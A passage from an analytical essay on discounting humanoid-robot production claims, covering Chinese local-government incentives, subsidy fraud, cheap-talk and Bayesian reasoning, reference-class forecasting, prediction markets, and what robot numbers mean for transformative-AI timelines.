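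Public money has a similar effect, because officials must show what they bought with it. An inspector can easily count 100 robots, but only an expert can judge the quality of 100 hours of robot training data. Robot purchases are therefore easier to defend, even where data or engineers would be more useful. Jin Ge of the robot maker Lingyu told 李 and colleagues that revenue would fall sharply at companies relying on government orders if local budgets shrank.

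Beijing Daily, the city's Communist Party newspaper, has criticised this behaviour. Its commentary *“防止盲目跟风”，听懂国家发改委的屡屡提醒* (2026) says that some places treat concepts as projects and plans as capacity, and build industrial parks before they have an industry. It adds that some rush to assemble whole robots and avoid the harder work on core technology. It partly blames officials' desire for visible achievements. The commentary names no cities and gives no figures, so it is better evidence of concern within the Party than of how common the problem is.

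The same commentary argues that the many governments trying to copy Hefei's successful investments in new industries should copy its careful decisions, not its bets on particular companies. Cities that made similar bets and lost attract fewer study tours, so the strategy looks safer to visiting officials than it is.

### Evidence from China's economic statistics

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how these incentives affect figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, they compared the provinces' figures with those of the National Bureau of Statistics. Local governments fund the local statistical offices and promote their staff. The national bureau adds censuses and other records to the same survey data and publishes a lower estimate.

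Since the mid-2000s, the provinces' GDP figures have added up to about 5% more than the national figure. The excess came entirely from industry when GDP was measured by production, and mainly from investment when it was measured by spending. By 2016, the provinces' investment figures together exceeded the national one by 13% of GDP. Their consumption figures matched the national total almost exactly. Officials seem to have inflated only the figures their superiors rewarded.

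The researchers then tested whether the national bureau's corrections were large enough. They compared its figures with value-added tax, which the tax authority collects separately and local statisticians cannot easily invent. They also estimated how, before 2008, local GDP had varied with night-time lights seen from satellites, electricity use, rail freight, trade and national tax revenue, and used that relationship to predict GDP in later years. Both methods suggested that the bureau's corrections were roughly right until about 2008 and too small afterwards. The tax method implied that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate. Over six years, that would leave the economy about a tenth smaller than the official figures suggested.

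The second method assumes that the earlier relationship still held after 2008. A shift from steel mills to software would weaken that relationship, because software needs little freight or electricity. But the two methods gave similar corrections province by province, which makes it less likely that either is badly wrong. In the mid-1990s the bias was downward, with the provinces' total 4% to 6% below the national figure.

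As with these statistics, officials help produce figures on humanoid robots that affect their own careers. If the same pattern holds, they are most likely to inflate the number of robots deployed, the number of training sites opened and the amount of money invested, because governments announce these figures. They are probably less likely to inflate hours of useful work for now, because few officials have a target for them.

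The GDP study is good evidence that officials respond to targets, but it doesn't show how much to subtract from a robot count. Local officials don't control humanoid data as they do GDP data, because private research firms also count humanoids and some makers publish audited sales. A 5% exaggeration would also hardly matter when estimates of humanoid numbers differ by a factor of two.

### The electric-vehicle subsidy fraud

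Subsidies give companies their own reason to help officials reach a target. *China's Government* (Xu) reports that in 2016 the Ministry of Finance inspected about 90 makers of electric and hybrid vehicles and some 401,000 vehicles. The ministry found that five companies had illegally obtained 1.01 billion yuan in subsidies. *Five NEV swindlers exposed, punished* (Li, 2016) reports that they had claimed to have sold 3,547 vehicles that were unfinished or unsold. The subsidies averaged about 285,000 yuan a vehicle.

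The ministry fined the companies, ordered them to return the money and cut off their subsidies. Those 3,547 vehicles were less than 1% of the number inspected, but Caixin Global's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (2017) put the total estimated fraud at 10 billion yuan, of which the government had recovered less than a quarter. *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b* (Wang, 2017) reported that state auditors also found idle vehicles and charging posts.

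Guangzhou's government made headlines with its target of putting 10,000 electric and hybrid vehicles on the road between 2013 and 2015, and it reached 14,600, or 146% of that target. It met only 40% of its target for the charging points that made the cars practical, according to the city's audit office (2018). The auditors did not call this fraud.

The problems with humanoids seem closer to the unused electric vehicles and missing charging points than to the invented vehicle sales. The robots at data-collection centres exist, even if they supply no useful robot-hours. Nobody has published evidence that a humanoid maker claimed subsidies for robots it never built. The incentive to inflate claims was also stronger for electric vehicles, because the central government paid a large sum for each one.

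A subsidy that covers only part of a robot's price can still reward a fake sale if the maker secretly refunds the buyer. If a local government pays 30% of the price of a 200,000 yuan robot and the maker returns the full price to the buyer, the two can share 60,000 yuan of public money without a real purchase. Minhang partly guards against this by giving its purchase aid only when the buyer has no ties to the maker, has developed the product further and has used it successfully. Two unrelated companies could still collude, but they would need a working robot to show the inspectors.

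### Why Beijing wants fewer makers and cities want more

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has warned repeatedly about crowding in new industries. In August 2025 it promised to stop companies and local governments from blindly following trends. That November its spokesperson, Li Chao, said there were more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them startups or companies from other industries, according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025). Li warned that near-identical products could flood the market and squeeze out research. Fortune (2025) described Li's remarks as a rare official warning about the industry.

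At the press conference where Li gave this warning, Li also said that the industry was growing by more than 50% a year and that market researchers expected it to reach 100 billion yuan by 2030, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025). A bubble warning can also help the industry's largest companies. Shares in UBTech rose more than 4% the day after the press conference because investors thought it might benefit if weaker rivals disappeared, according to Bloomberg's *中国警告* (2025).

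Li repeated the warning on 28 August 2026, while saying that robots were moving from small trials to large-scale use, according to 第一财经. The central government and the cities have different reasons to welcome another robot maker. Suppose the country needs 50,000 robots a year and existing factories can already build them. A mayor would still have good reason to attract a new factory, because the city would gain jobs, taxes and publicity even if every robot the factory sold replaced one from another city. The country would gain no extra sales and would have paid for a factory it didn't need.

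Most of these companies are tiny. CCID Media counted more than 140 Chinese makers in 2025. Subtracting AgiBot's and Unitree's shipments from its total of 14,400 leaves an average of fewer than 30 robots for each of the others. A few large makers would probably build robots more cheaply, but when a small one closes, its city loses jobs and a place in the industry. Local governments therefore have a reason to keep weak firms in business with subsidies and orders, and the robots they order count as shipments.

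The central government seems to prefer a few strong companies. Regulators approved Unitree's listing in July 2026, 104 days after accepting its application, the fastest under the procedure Unitree used. Two months later, they slowed other humanoid listings. But ministries have different jobs, and the NDRC's warnings compete with MIIT's push for more deployment. The June notice was an attempt to reconcile the two by asking provinces to choose different kinds of scenarios. The ministry also argued that shared training sites would prevent duplicate construction, according to China Electronics News (2026).

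New technical standards may do more than warnings to restrain claims. A draft national guide calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing what robots can do. If every maker had to run the same trials and report all of its attempts, a company could no longer show only its best video. Agreed definitions would also help outsiders compare shipment counts. But officials can meet the target of 100 with weak standards. MIIT has also invited the consortia in its campaign to help with the standards work, so robot makers will have a say in tests that could expose their robots' weaknesses.

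### How Chinese numbers travel abroad

High Chinese numbers can also be useful to China's competitors. The Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, is lobbying Washington for a national robotics strategy. Its president, Jeff Burnstein, told O'Brien that the United States had strong technology but China had "a lot more momentum on humanoids". In March 2025, companies including Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics had joined the group in Washington to ask Congress for such a strategy and a federal office to promote the industry.

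China's lead in shipments is real, and Burnstein added that it remained to be seen who would win. Still, his members would benefit from public support, and a larger Chinese lead strengthens the case for it. A lobbyist could cite the Chinese committee's figure of more than 40,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026, although Counterpoint counted about 22,000 worldwide. The committee would gain prestige and the American companies might gain subsidies, so neither would have much reason to correct the number.

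Shipments are also a poor measure of which country uses robots more productively. Unitree's humanoids were the most common at the Silicon Valley conference O'Brien attended, partly because American researchers buy them to test their own software. Each robot they buy counts as a Chinese shipment, even if it mainly helps an American laboratory.

In April 2025, South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance, a group of about 40 companies, universities and research institutes, to make the country a leader in humanoid robots by 2030. Because that goal is relative to competitors, an inflated count of Chinese humanoids would make South Korea look further behind and strengthen the members' case for funding. This incentive makes the numbers they use worth checking, but doesn't show that they have exaggerated.

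### When a target comes true

China has exceeded industrial targets that once looked ambitious. In 2016 it planned to have at least 105 gigawatts of solar power by 2020, and it had about 130 by the end of 2017. In 2020 the government wanted electric and hybrid vehicles to make up about 20% of new car sales by 2025. They passed 25% in 2022, six years after the Ministry of Finance exposed the subsidy fraud, so a programme that leads to false sales can also lead to a real industry.

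A government's production target, like a startup's, can help make itself achievable by encouraging suppliers to invest. The resulting lower prices can attract customers who need no subsidy. MERICS sees a parallel with electric cars, where state support helped many Chinese companies survive long enough to learn to make cheap vehicles and then good ones. Humanoid makers can already use some of the same batteries, sensors and suppliers.

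Solar panels and electric cars are also the precedents supporters would naturally choose. Bloomberg points to bicycle sharing and semiconductors, where investment booms ended in shake-outs that eliminated many small companies. Beijing Daily adds in a commentary that the solar and electric car industries went through periods of excess capacity and thin profits. A country can meet its target even if most of the companies and cities that pursued it lose money.

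Counting units is a less reliable way to measure useful output for humanoids than for either precedent, because a humanoid may arrive on time and still be unable to do the job. A solar panel produces electricity as soon as someone connects it, and a buyer can drive an electric car home.

MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and cites an estimate that factories would find one worthwhile at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's pay. Makers have shipped about 60,000 humanoids so far. If the price starts at 400,000 yuan and falls by 20% each time the total number ever built doubles, roughly as it did for solar panels, a rough calculation suggests that the total would need to reach about 1 million to bring the price down to 160,000 yuan.

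That assumes each robot does as much work as a person. If it does half as much, as UBTech's founder has said of humanoids in Chinese factories, it is worth only 80,000 yuan, and makers would have to build about 9 million to bring the price down that far. Doubling the robots' productivity would reduce the number makers had to build before factories found them worth buying by about 8 million.

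## How to discount a claim

Few people who read a robot forecast can inspect the factory or ask suppliers how many joints they have delivered. They can still judge how much of the forecast to believe by asking five questions.

1. Which count does the claim use, and for what place and period? A capacity figure is no evidence about customers, and a total since the company's founding is not a yearly rate.
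2. Who gains if people believe it? This includes whoever repeats the claim, such as a bank, a supplier or a mayor.
3. What would a false statement cost the speaker? A wrong forecast in a speech costs little, while a false prospectus can lead to very large fines.
4. Does the source have evidence of its own, or does it repeat someone else's number?
5. How did the speaker's earlier claims of the same kind turn out?

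The answers overlap, so applying a separate discount for each would reduce the claim too much. Suppose a reader halves a target because the maker is raising money, again because the newspaper only repeats the maker, and a third time because the maker missed its last target. That leaves an eighth of the claim, but it counts the pressure to raise money twice, because the missed target already reflects that pressure. When a company has a long record of similar claims, the reader can use that record in place of most of the other discounts. Hardly any humanoid company has one yet, so the speaker's incentives matter a great deal.

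### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it or hold the speaker to it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker knows more than the listener and their interests differ somewhat, the speaker can credibly convey only a rough range. That range narrows as their interests get closer.

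Suppose a maker knows how many robots it will build next year, while investors know only that every number from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely. The maker wants them to expect 1,000 more robots than it will build. If investors believed its figure, it would add 1,000 to the true number. Investors would learn to subtract 1,000, so the maker would add 2,000, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

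The maker can still credibly make a vaguer statement, such as whether it will build more or fewer than 3,000 robots. Investors who hear "fewer" expect 1,500 on average, and those who hear "more" expect 6,500. A maker that will build exactly 3,000 wants investors to expect 4,000, which is 2,500 away from both averages, so it has no preference between the two messages. Makers below the cutoff prefer to say "fewer" and those above it prefer to say "more", so no maker has a reason to lie.

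The formula for the cutoff between two messages follows from the model's equations, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets out for economics students at MIT:

cutoff = 5,000 − 2 × the exaggeration the maker would like investors to believe

If the maker wants investors to expect 2,500 extra robots, the cutoff falls to zero and investors learn nothing from its statements. Another outcome, called babbling, is always possible: listeners ignore the speaker, who therefore has no reason to be truthful. Babbling is the only outcome when a speaker wants listeners to believe the highest number possible. A startup whose valuation rises with every extra robot investors expect is close to this case.

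Most real statements carry some penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable information, which speakers can withhold but cannot falsify. A market forecast made on stage is close to cheap talk, and audited revenue is close to verifiable information.

A maker can also back its claims with money. Suppose it sells robots for $50,000 and promises a full refund for any that works fewer than 1,000 hours in its first year. If half its robots fall short, it will refund an average of $25,000 per robot sold. If only 5% do, it will refund $2,500. A maker with bad robots would lose too much money by making the same offer, so the guarantee is much better evidence than a video. This works only if customers think the maker will still have the money in a year.

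Statements that hurt the speaker also deserve more weight. Wolitzky explains that if everyone knows a speaker would like to exaggerate, listeners can believe an admission that the true value is very low. Lambert reports that on Tesla's October earnings call, one of its engineers told an analyst that the hand was among the hardest parts of Optimus to design and that its custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk, an enthusiast for the robot with little reason to invent such problems, agreed about the hand.

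But an admission can also help the speaker. Musk moved customer deliveries to the end of 2027, which reduced the risk of missing another date soon. We should therefore give more weight to his statement that the hands were not ready than to his forecast of when they would be. He also promised a video within a month or two of Optimus doing tasks that Tesla had not pre-programmed. Anyone can check by late December 2026 whether he kept that promise, so it will add a little to his record.

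### How far an announcement should move belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose we think a maker has a 20% chance of delivering 10,000 robots next year, or odds of 0.25, and it then announces a target of 10,000. Suppose also that 95% of makers on course to deliver that many would announce such a target, as would 85% of those that will fall short, because the target helps them raise money. The announcement raises the odds to 0.25 × 95/85, or about 0.28, and the probability to 22%.

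The table applies the same rule to other evidence, always starting from 20%. All the chances are illustrative.

| What we learn | Chance if the maker will deliver 10,000 | Chance if it will not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker announces the target | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| The maker announces no target | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| An unrelated customer pays in advance for 2,000 robots | 60% | 10% | 60% |
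| The maker admits that its joints wear out within a month | 10% | 60% | 4% |

Nearly every maker announces a large target, so a maker's silence is stronger evidence than an announcement. This makes gaps in company reports worth noticing, such as the dash that Hale found where Tesla's report should give its Optimus capacity. The dash could also be due to a lawyer's caution, so it is weaker evidence than the second row suggests.

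Readers will disagree about the percentages, but only their ratio matters. Someone who thinks makers that will fall short announce big targets 30% of the time would raise the probability to 44%. It helps to ask how often a maker that will fall short would have issued the same press release.

### Sources that repeat one another

A claim often seems stronger because several banks, newspapers and research firms repeat it. If their errors are correlated, though, they carry less information than their number suggests. For n sources that are equally reliable, with the same correlation r between every pair of errors:

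equivalent number of independent sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each source's error has variance v, the average of n independent sources has variance v/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and dividing v by this variance gives the formula.

| Correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 50 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
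| 0 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

With a correlation of 0.8, five sources carry the information of about 1.2, and even a million would not reach 1.25.

Suppose each of five reports alone would double the odds that a maker will meet its target. If they were independent, they would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a probability of 20% to 89%. At a correlation of 0.8, they multiply the odds by only about 2.3, and the probability rises to 36%. (This assumes the errors follow a normal distribution.)

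Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between humanoid forecasts, so 0.8 is a guess. Readers can estimate it roughly by tracing each figure to its source. If three analysts interviewed the same parts suppliers, and those suppliers were quoting one robot maker's schedule, the correlation is close to 1. A shipment tracker that collects sales records adds much more information than another forecast based on that schedule.

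The formula deals only with random errors. If every source accepts the same inflated target, averaging a thousand of them gives an equally inflated answer.

### Correcting a forecast with past cases

The simplest way to allow for a forecaster's bias is to look at how similar forecasts turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team that worked with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to write a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and took another eight years.

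Flyvbjerg turned this lesson into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of comparable past projects, works out how far their results differed from the plans, and places the new project within that spread. Because the correction comes from outcomes, the forecaster does not need to know whether earlier planners were sincere or lying.

In 2004 the British government adopted correction factors for the cost of transport projects, based on Flyvbjerg's work with the consultancy Cowi. Planners add these percentages to their estimates:

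| Type of project | Added for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Added for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

The promoter of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for surprises and optimism. Ove Arup, a firm reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament's committee, applied the rail factors instead. It estimated that the project needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

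*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that planners can bring the optimism back if they reduce the correction without objective evidence that their project is unusually safe. A robot maker that says its new factory is unlike earlier ones should therefore have to support that claim with evidence, such as a production record.

Promoters also have little reason to correct their own forecasts. Flyvbjerg notes that a city competing for rail funds would lose out if it alone gave honest numbers. He proposes independent reviews and penalties for people who repeatedly mislead. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that deliberate misrepresentation is likely to be the main bias in big, strategically important projects, while honest optimism matters more in small ones. Humanoid factories and stock-market listings look more like the big projects, so outsiders will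 usually have to correct the forecasts themselves.

The British factors for roads came from 172 completed projects. If overruns have a standard deviation of 29.9 percentage points, as Flyvbjerg found for roads, the standard error of the average is about 2.3 points with 172 projects and 13 points with five. An average overrun of 20% from five projects could therefore easily be 7% or 33% in a larger sample. Extreme results are even harder to estimate. If the new project resembles those in the class, it has a one in six chance of going worse than all of them when the class has five projects, compared with one in 173 when it has 172.

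Humanoid forecasts are still a tiny reference class. The first industry-wide forecasts for 2026 from Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank will probably prove too low by a factor of about three. Musk's forecast of several thousand Optimus robots in 2025 was much too high, and Nomura's forecast of 25,000 Optimus shipments in 2026 also looks much too high. A single correction factor averaged over all four would make either the industry forecasts or the Optimus forecasts worse. Separating the two groups makes more sense, but it leaves only two cases in each, and they are hardly independent.

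A broader class would provide more cases, but the analyst has to choose it, and a sceptic might pick driverless cars while an enthusiast might pick solar panels. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies and that the method may miss outcomes with no historical precedent. The best defence is to try several classes and report how much the answer changes.

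### From a headline to hours of work

Of the 18,000 humanoid robots that makers reportedly shipped worldwide in 2025, IDC assigned more than 85% to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, which leaves fewer than 2,700 for all other uses. Chinese purchasing records suggest a similar pattern, since according to 宋, educational institutions accounted for 63.82% of publicly disclosed humanoid tenders that year.

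IDC described factory and warehouse use as early pilots, so many of the 2,700 were probably on trial. The other inputs in the table are assumptions about the first full year after delivery, counted as 250 working days.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots left after display, education and guiding | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Share deployed at a customer's site | 30% | 60% | 90% |
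| Hours run per working day | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of those hours on work the customer needs | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of that work done without teleoperation | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Useful robot-hours in the year | 61,000 | 709,000 | 4.6 million |
| Full-time workers with the same hours | 34 | 390 | 2,600 |

In the middle case, the 18,000 robots in the headline work as many hours as about 390 people. If they work at half human speed, they do the work of fewer than 200 people. The table leaves out paid entertainment because those hours don't measure factory labour.

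The middle case assumes that each deployed robot runs for 1,250 hours a year, which is the total that Figure reported for its BMW pilot. That was one of the best-documented humanoid pilots, so 1,250 may be too high for a typical pilot. An engineer at a robot company told 宋 that a ten-minute demonstration had needed countless rounds of adjustment. 宋 also judged that robots could not yet work an eight-hour day unattended.

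The high estimate is 76 times the low one. Daily running time contributes most to the gap, because it varies fivefold. A journalist questioning a robot maker should therefore first ask how many hours its robots ran at customers' sites last month. If there is time for a second question, it should be about remote operators.

The 18,000 shipments and 120,000 intended orders cannot be used to calculate a conversion rate, so dividing them does not show that 15% of orders turn into robots. The orders were for Chinese makers and had built up by January 2026. Their delivery dates are unpublished, and some may be in 2027 or later. The shipments were worldwide, covered 2025 and included robots that were never part of those orders.

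To find a real conversion rate, someone would have to follow a fixed group of orders, such as all those signed in January 2026, and record after one and two years how many robots customers had accepted and paid for. According to 宋, companies rarely publish the contracts, payments and acceptance documents needed for this.

### Discounting too much

A reader who took a lower estimate at every step could end up as wrong as the most excited investor. Forecasts of total shipments one or two years ahead have mostly been too low, so past errors don't support cutting them. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports one of many upward revisions, Morgan Stanley's increase to its 2026 forecast. Past errors do support cutting forecasts of factory use, such as Counterpoint's for 2027, which looks much too high so far.

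Technical progress could also make the discount out of date quickly. Moving from the middle to the high case in the table multiplies useful hours by 6.5 without adding any robots. Better software might achieve part of that in robots that customers already own, although it cannot make a fragile hand last longer. Building more robots would take longer. In an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. Demand would be nearly unlimited, but production would take time to catch up because factories would still have to make every robot from physical parts.

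Deciding in advance what evidence would remove the discount makes it harder to dismiss each new result as one more pilot. For example, a reader might commit to using the high case once an unrelated customer reports that 100 humanoids each did 2,000 hours of needed work in a year without remote operators.

### When sceptics have something to gain

The five questions apply to sceptics too. A short seller, who bets that a share price will fall, profits if investors lose faith in a robot maker. A rival benefits when customers doubt a competitor's demonstrations. Daiva Rakauskaitė, the fund manager whom Electronic Specifier quoted on the humanoid bubble, contrasted humanoids with industrial and logistics robots that already earn revenue. Her €35 million startup fund could benefit if investors moved from humanoids to other robotics companies in its region.

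Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba vacuum maker iRobot, has called Musk's vision of robots in the home "pure fantasy thinking", according to Fortune (2026). Brooks predicts that successful robots will have wheels and won't look human. He also co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to prefer wheels, though he may equally have started the company because he already believed in them.

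Readers can check Brooks's arguments separately from his motives. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he disputes that robots will become cheaper at the pace computers did. Engineers halved the number of electrons in a circuit's current about 22 times, a roughly four-million-fold reduction, and the circuits still worked. A robot that lifts real objects cannot shrink like that. Brooks thinks today's robots are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so shrinking them might eventually cut their price to a quarter.

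Unitree's average humanoid price fell to less than a third of its 2023 level in two years. Part of that drop came from selling smaller models, but the drop suggests that Brooks underestimated the savings from mass production and competition. His physical argument still makes it unlikely that robot prices will fall by a factor of a thousand.

Brooks also argues that physical systems take decades to spread. He first rode in a self-driving Waymo car on a California freeway in 2012, and 13 years later he could still take such a ride only in limited areas of a few American cities. This is one carefully chosen case, and driverless cars face a higher safety standard than a fenced-off factory robot. But it shows how long it can take to get from a good demonstration to wide use.

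Brooks and Musk agree that hands are a major obstacle. Brooks doubts that robots can learn dexterity from today's training data because almost nobody records the detailed forces and touch that people feel. Since Brooks favours wheeled robots and Musk sells humanoids, their agreement about hands is better evidence than agreement between two parts suppliers about demand.

### Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

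In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, usually $1, if an event happens. A price of 9 cents implies a probability of about 9%. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus instead combine the estimates of people who stake no money. Both reward accuracy, but their questions about humanoids often measure something other than what a reader would expect from the headline, which limits their use as a way around the incentives of makers and banks.

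Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Tesla Has 'Massive Advantage' Before Selling Optimus in the Market* (2026) reports that on 24 August 2026, Polymarket traders gave Tesla a 9% chance of releasing Optimus by the end of the year, down from a peak of 33% about a month earlier. Under the rules listed by Struct, Tesla must offer a humanoid to the general public through an official channel. A paid pre-order is enough, so Tesla could meet the condition without delivering a robot. Putting 20,000 robots to work in its own factories would not count.

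The price was based on very little money. In June, Struct showed about $6,000 of trading by 104 traders, an average of less than $60 each, and $1,455 of liquidity, the money available to trade against. One person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the odds noticeably. Asterisk (2026) notes that markets become more accurate as more people bet. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi now handle billions of dollars a month, but most of that is bet on other kinds of questions.

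Kalshi has a similar contract, which stood at 17% in June. According to Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?*, it pays out if "the Tesla Optimus (or another humanoid robot)" is on sale to the public before 31 December 2026. Read literally, the words in brackets could include a robot from another company, and several other companies already sell humanoids. But Tesla is the source for the outcome under the rules, so the words probably mean another Tesla robot. A trader has to estimate both what Tesla will do and how Kalshi will interpret the wording.

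Tesla's robotaxi launch shows how much the wording can matter. In June 2025, while investors celebrated the launch, the odds of it happening fell on a betting market, according to Fortune (2025). The market's rules excluded services open only to invited testers, as well as a car driving itself from the factory to its buyer, which Tesla demonstrated that week.

Metaculus has more forecasters, but its question titles can mislead too. *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) has a deadline of the end of 2027, and its fine print counts 1,000 identical robots as mass production. That is a thousandth of the yearly design capacity of Tesla's Fremont line. The robots must also walk, pick things up and carry them without direct human control. The community's estimate was 10% in June 2025 and 33% by about October, with 162 forecasters, after rising 15 percentage points in a week.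 Tesla has since begun production and plans to build at least 10,000 robots for training, so that estimate is well out of date. Tesla may now find the autonomy requirement harder to meet than the production number.

Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) stood at 95% in September 2025, with a deadline at the end of that year. AgiBot's and Unitree's shipments that year suggest the forecasters were right, but they deserve only modest credit because most of the year's production had already happened by September.

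By July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000, up from 48% the previous September. Forecasters noted that many robots already cost less than that, so the outcome depends mainly on what counts as learning from video. They also listed uncertainty about the question's criteria as a reason to expect a "yes". The 74% therefore partly reflects an expectation that the question will be judged leniently.

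Some estimates fail simple checks. In October 2025, 23 forecasters in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. Much later, IDC forecast shipments of just over 750,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2030. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year from about 54,000 in 2026 to that number, makers will ship about 1.5 million over the five years, less than half of what the forecasters expected for homes alone.

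Mantic's *Will 10K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* listed inconsistent prices in February 2025. They implied an 87% chance that makers worldwide would build 10,000 humanoids before 2028 but only an 84% chance before 2029, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one. The same page gave a 27% chance of a million before 2028. To reach a million, makers would now have to build more than 900,000 in 2027.

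Market odds may also reflect the same claims they are used to check. Octagon AI, a site that publishes automated explanations of price changes, attributes a fall in Kalshi's Optimus price from 24% to 14% on 22 January 2026 to Musk's remark in Davos that a wide public release would not come until late 2027. This explanation is plausible but weak evidence, because software matched the news to the price change. If it is right, Musk's date and the market's odds come largely from the same source, so citing both adds little evidence.

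A more useful contract would be a bet on whether customers with no ties to a maker will report that its humanoids did at least 100,000 hours of needed work in 2027 without remote operators. Eighty robots working 1,250 hours each would reach that total. The bet would be hard to settle because so few customers publish the hours.

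## What the discount changes in forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasts of it include robots, and a forecaster who took robot makers' targets at face value could predict too early a date. But some of these forecasts would hardly change even if every humanoid maker had exaggerated tenfold.

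### Which milestones need robots

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, mainly because of new evidence on the length of coding tasks AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, and neither change had anything to do with robots.

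The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, also defines its main milestones by cognitive work. In the version where nobody slows down, AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task in December 2027, and robot factories multiply the following year. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and factory construction time. Only bottlenecks to AI progress could delay superintelligence in this scenario.

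Other milestones do need physical work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, asks when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. It would need to operate mines, power plants and chip factories. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a median of 50, according to Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

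| Milestone | What it requires | Effect of a shortage of useful robots |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI that can replace an AI company's programmers | Almost none |
| Superintelligence in *AI 2027* | AI better than the best humans at every cognitive task | Little |
| Sustained economic growth above 5% a year | More output, from better ideas or wider automation | Depends on which of the two supplies the growth |
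| Self-sufficient AI | AI and machines that need no human labour | A direct delay |

Transformative AI as defined above is closest to the third row. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two colleagues discuss whether the transformation will come mainly from superhuman researchers or from widespread automation. Their timelines for important milestones differ by a factor of two or three. Robots should matter much more to a reader who expects widespread automation to drive growth.

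### Where the robot numbers come from

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that robot factories that build more robot factories could double the number of robots in about a year, using today's machinery and plenty of capable AI to run it. Their main evidence is government data showing that American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper misprints both as billions). If all that output had been more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

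They also estimate how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. They put its cost at $100,000, after consulting a Goldman Sachs range of $30,000 to $150,000. A human manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise the cost, while AI would save on human labour, so they settle on a payback time of about a year.

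The paper therefore takes a price from Goldman Sachs but uses no bank forecast of the humanoid market. Its weakest source is ARK Invest, an investment firm whose funds have long held Tesla shares. ARK claims that the cost of robots halves each time production doubles, but Davidson and Hadshar note that it provides no raw data. They compare ARK's claim with learning rates in other industries and guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

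*AI 2027* also forecasts robot production without using company targets or bank forecasts. It relies on the conversion of car factories in the Second World War and on an estimate that a car plant can build about its own weight in cars in less than a year. America's car factories make about a million cars a month. In the version where governments slow down, an AI company buys a tenth of these factories and converts them to make 100,000 robots a month. Output of all kinds of new robots, including vehicles and assembly equipment, is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028.

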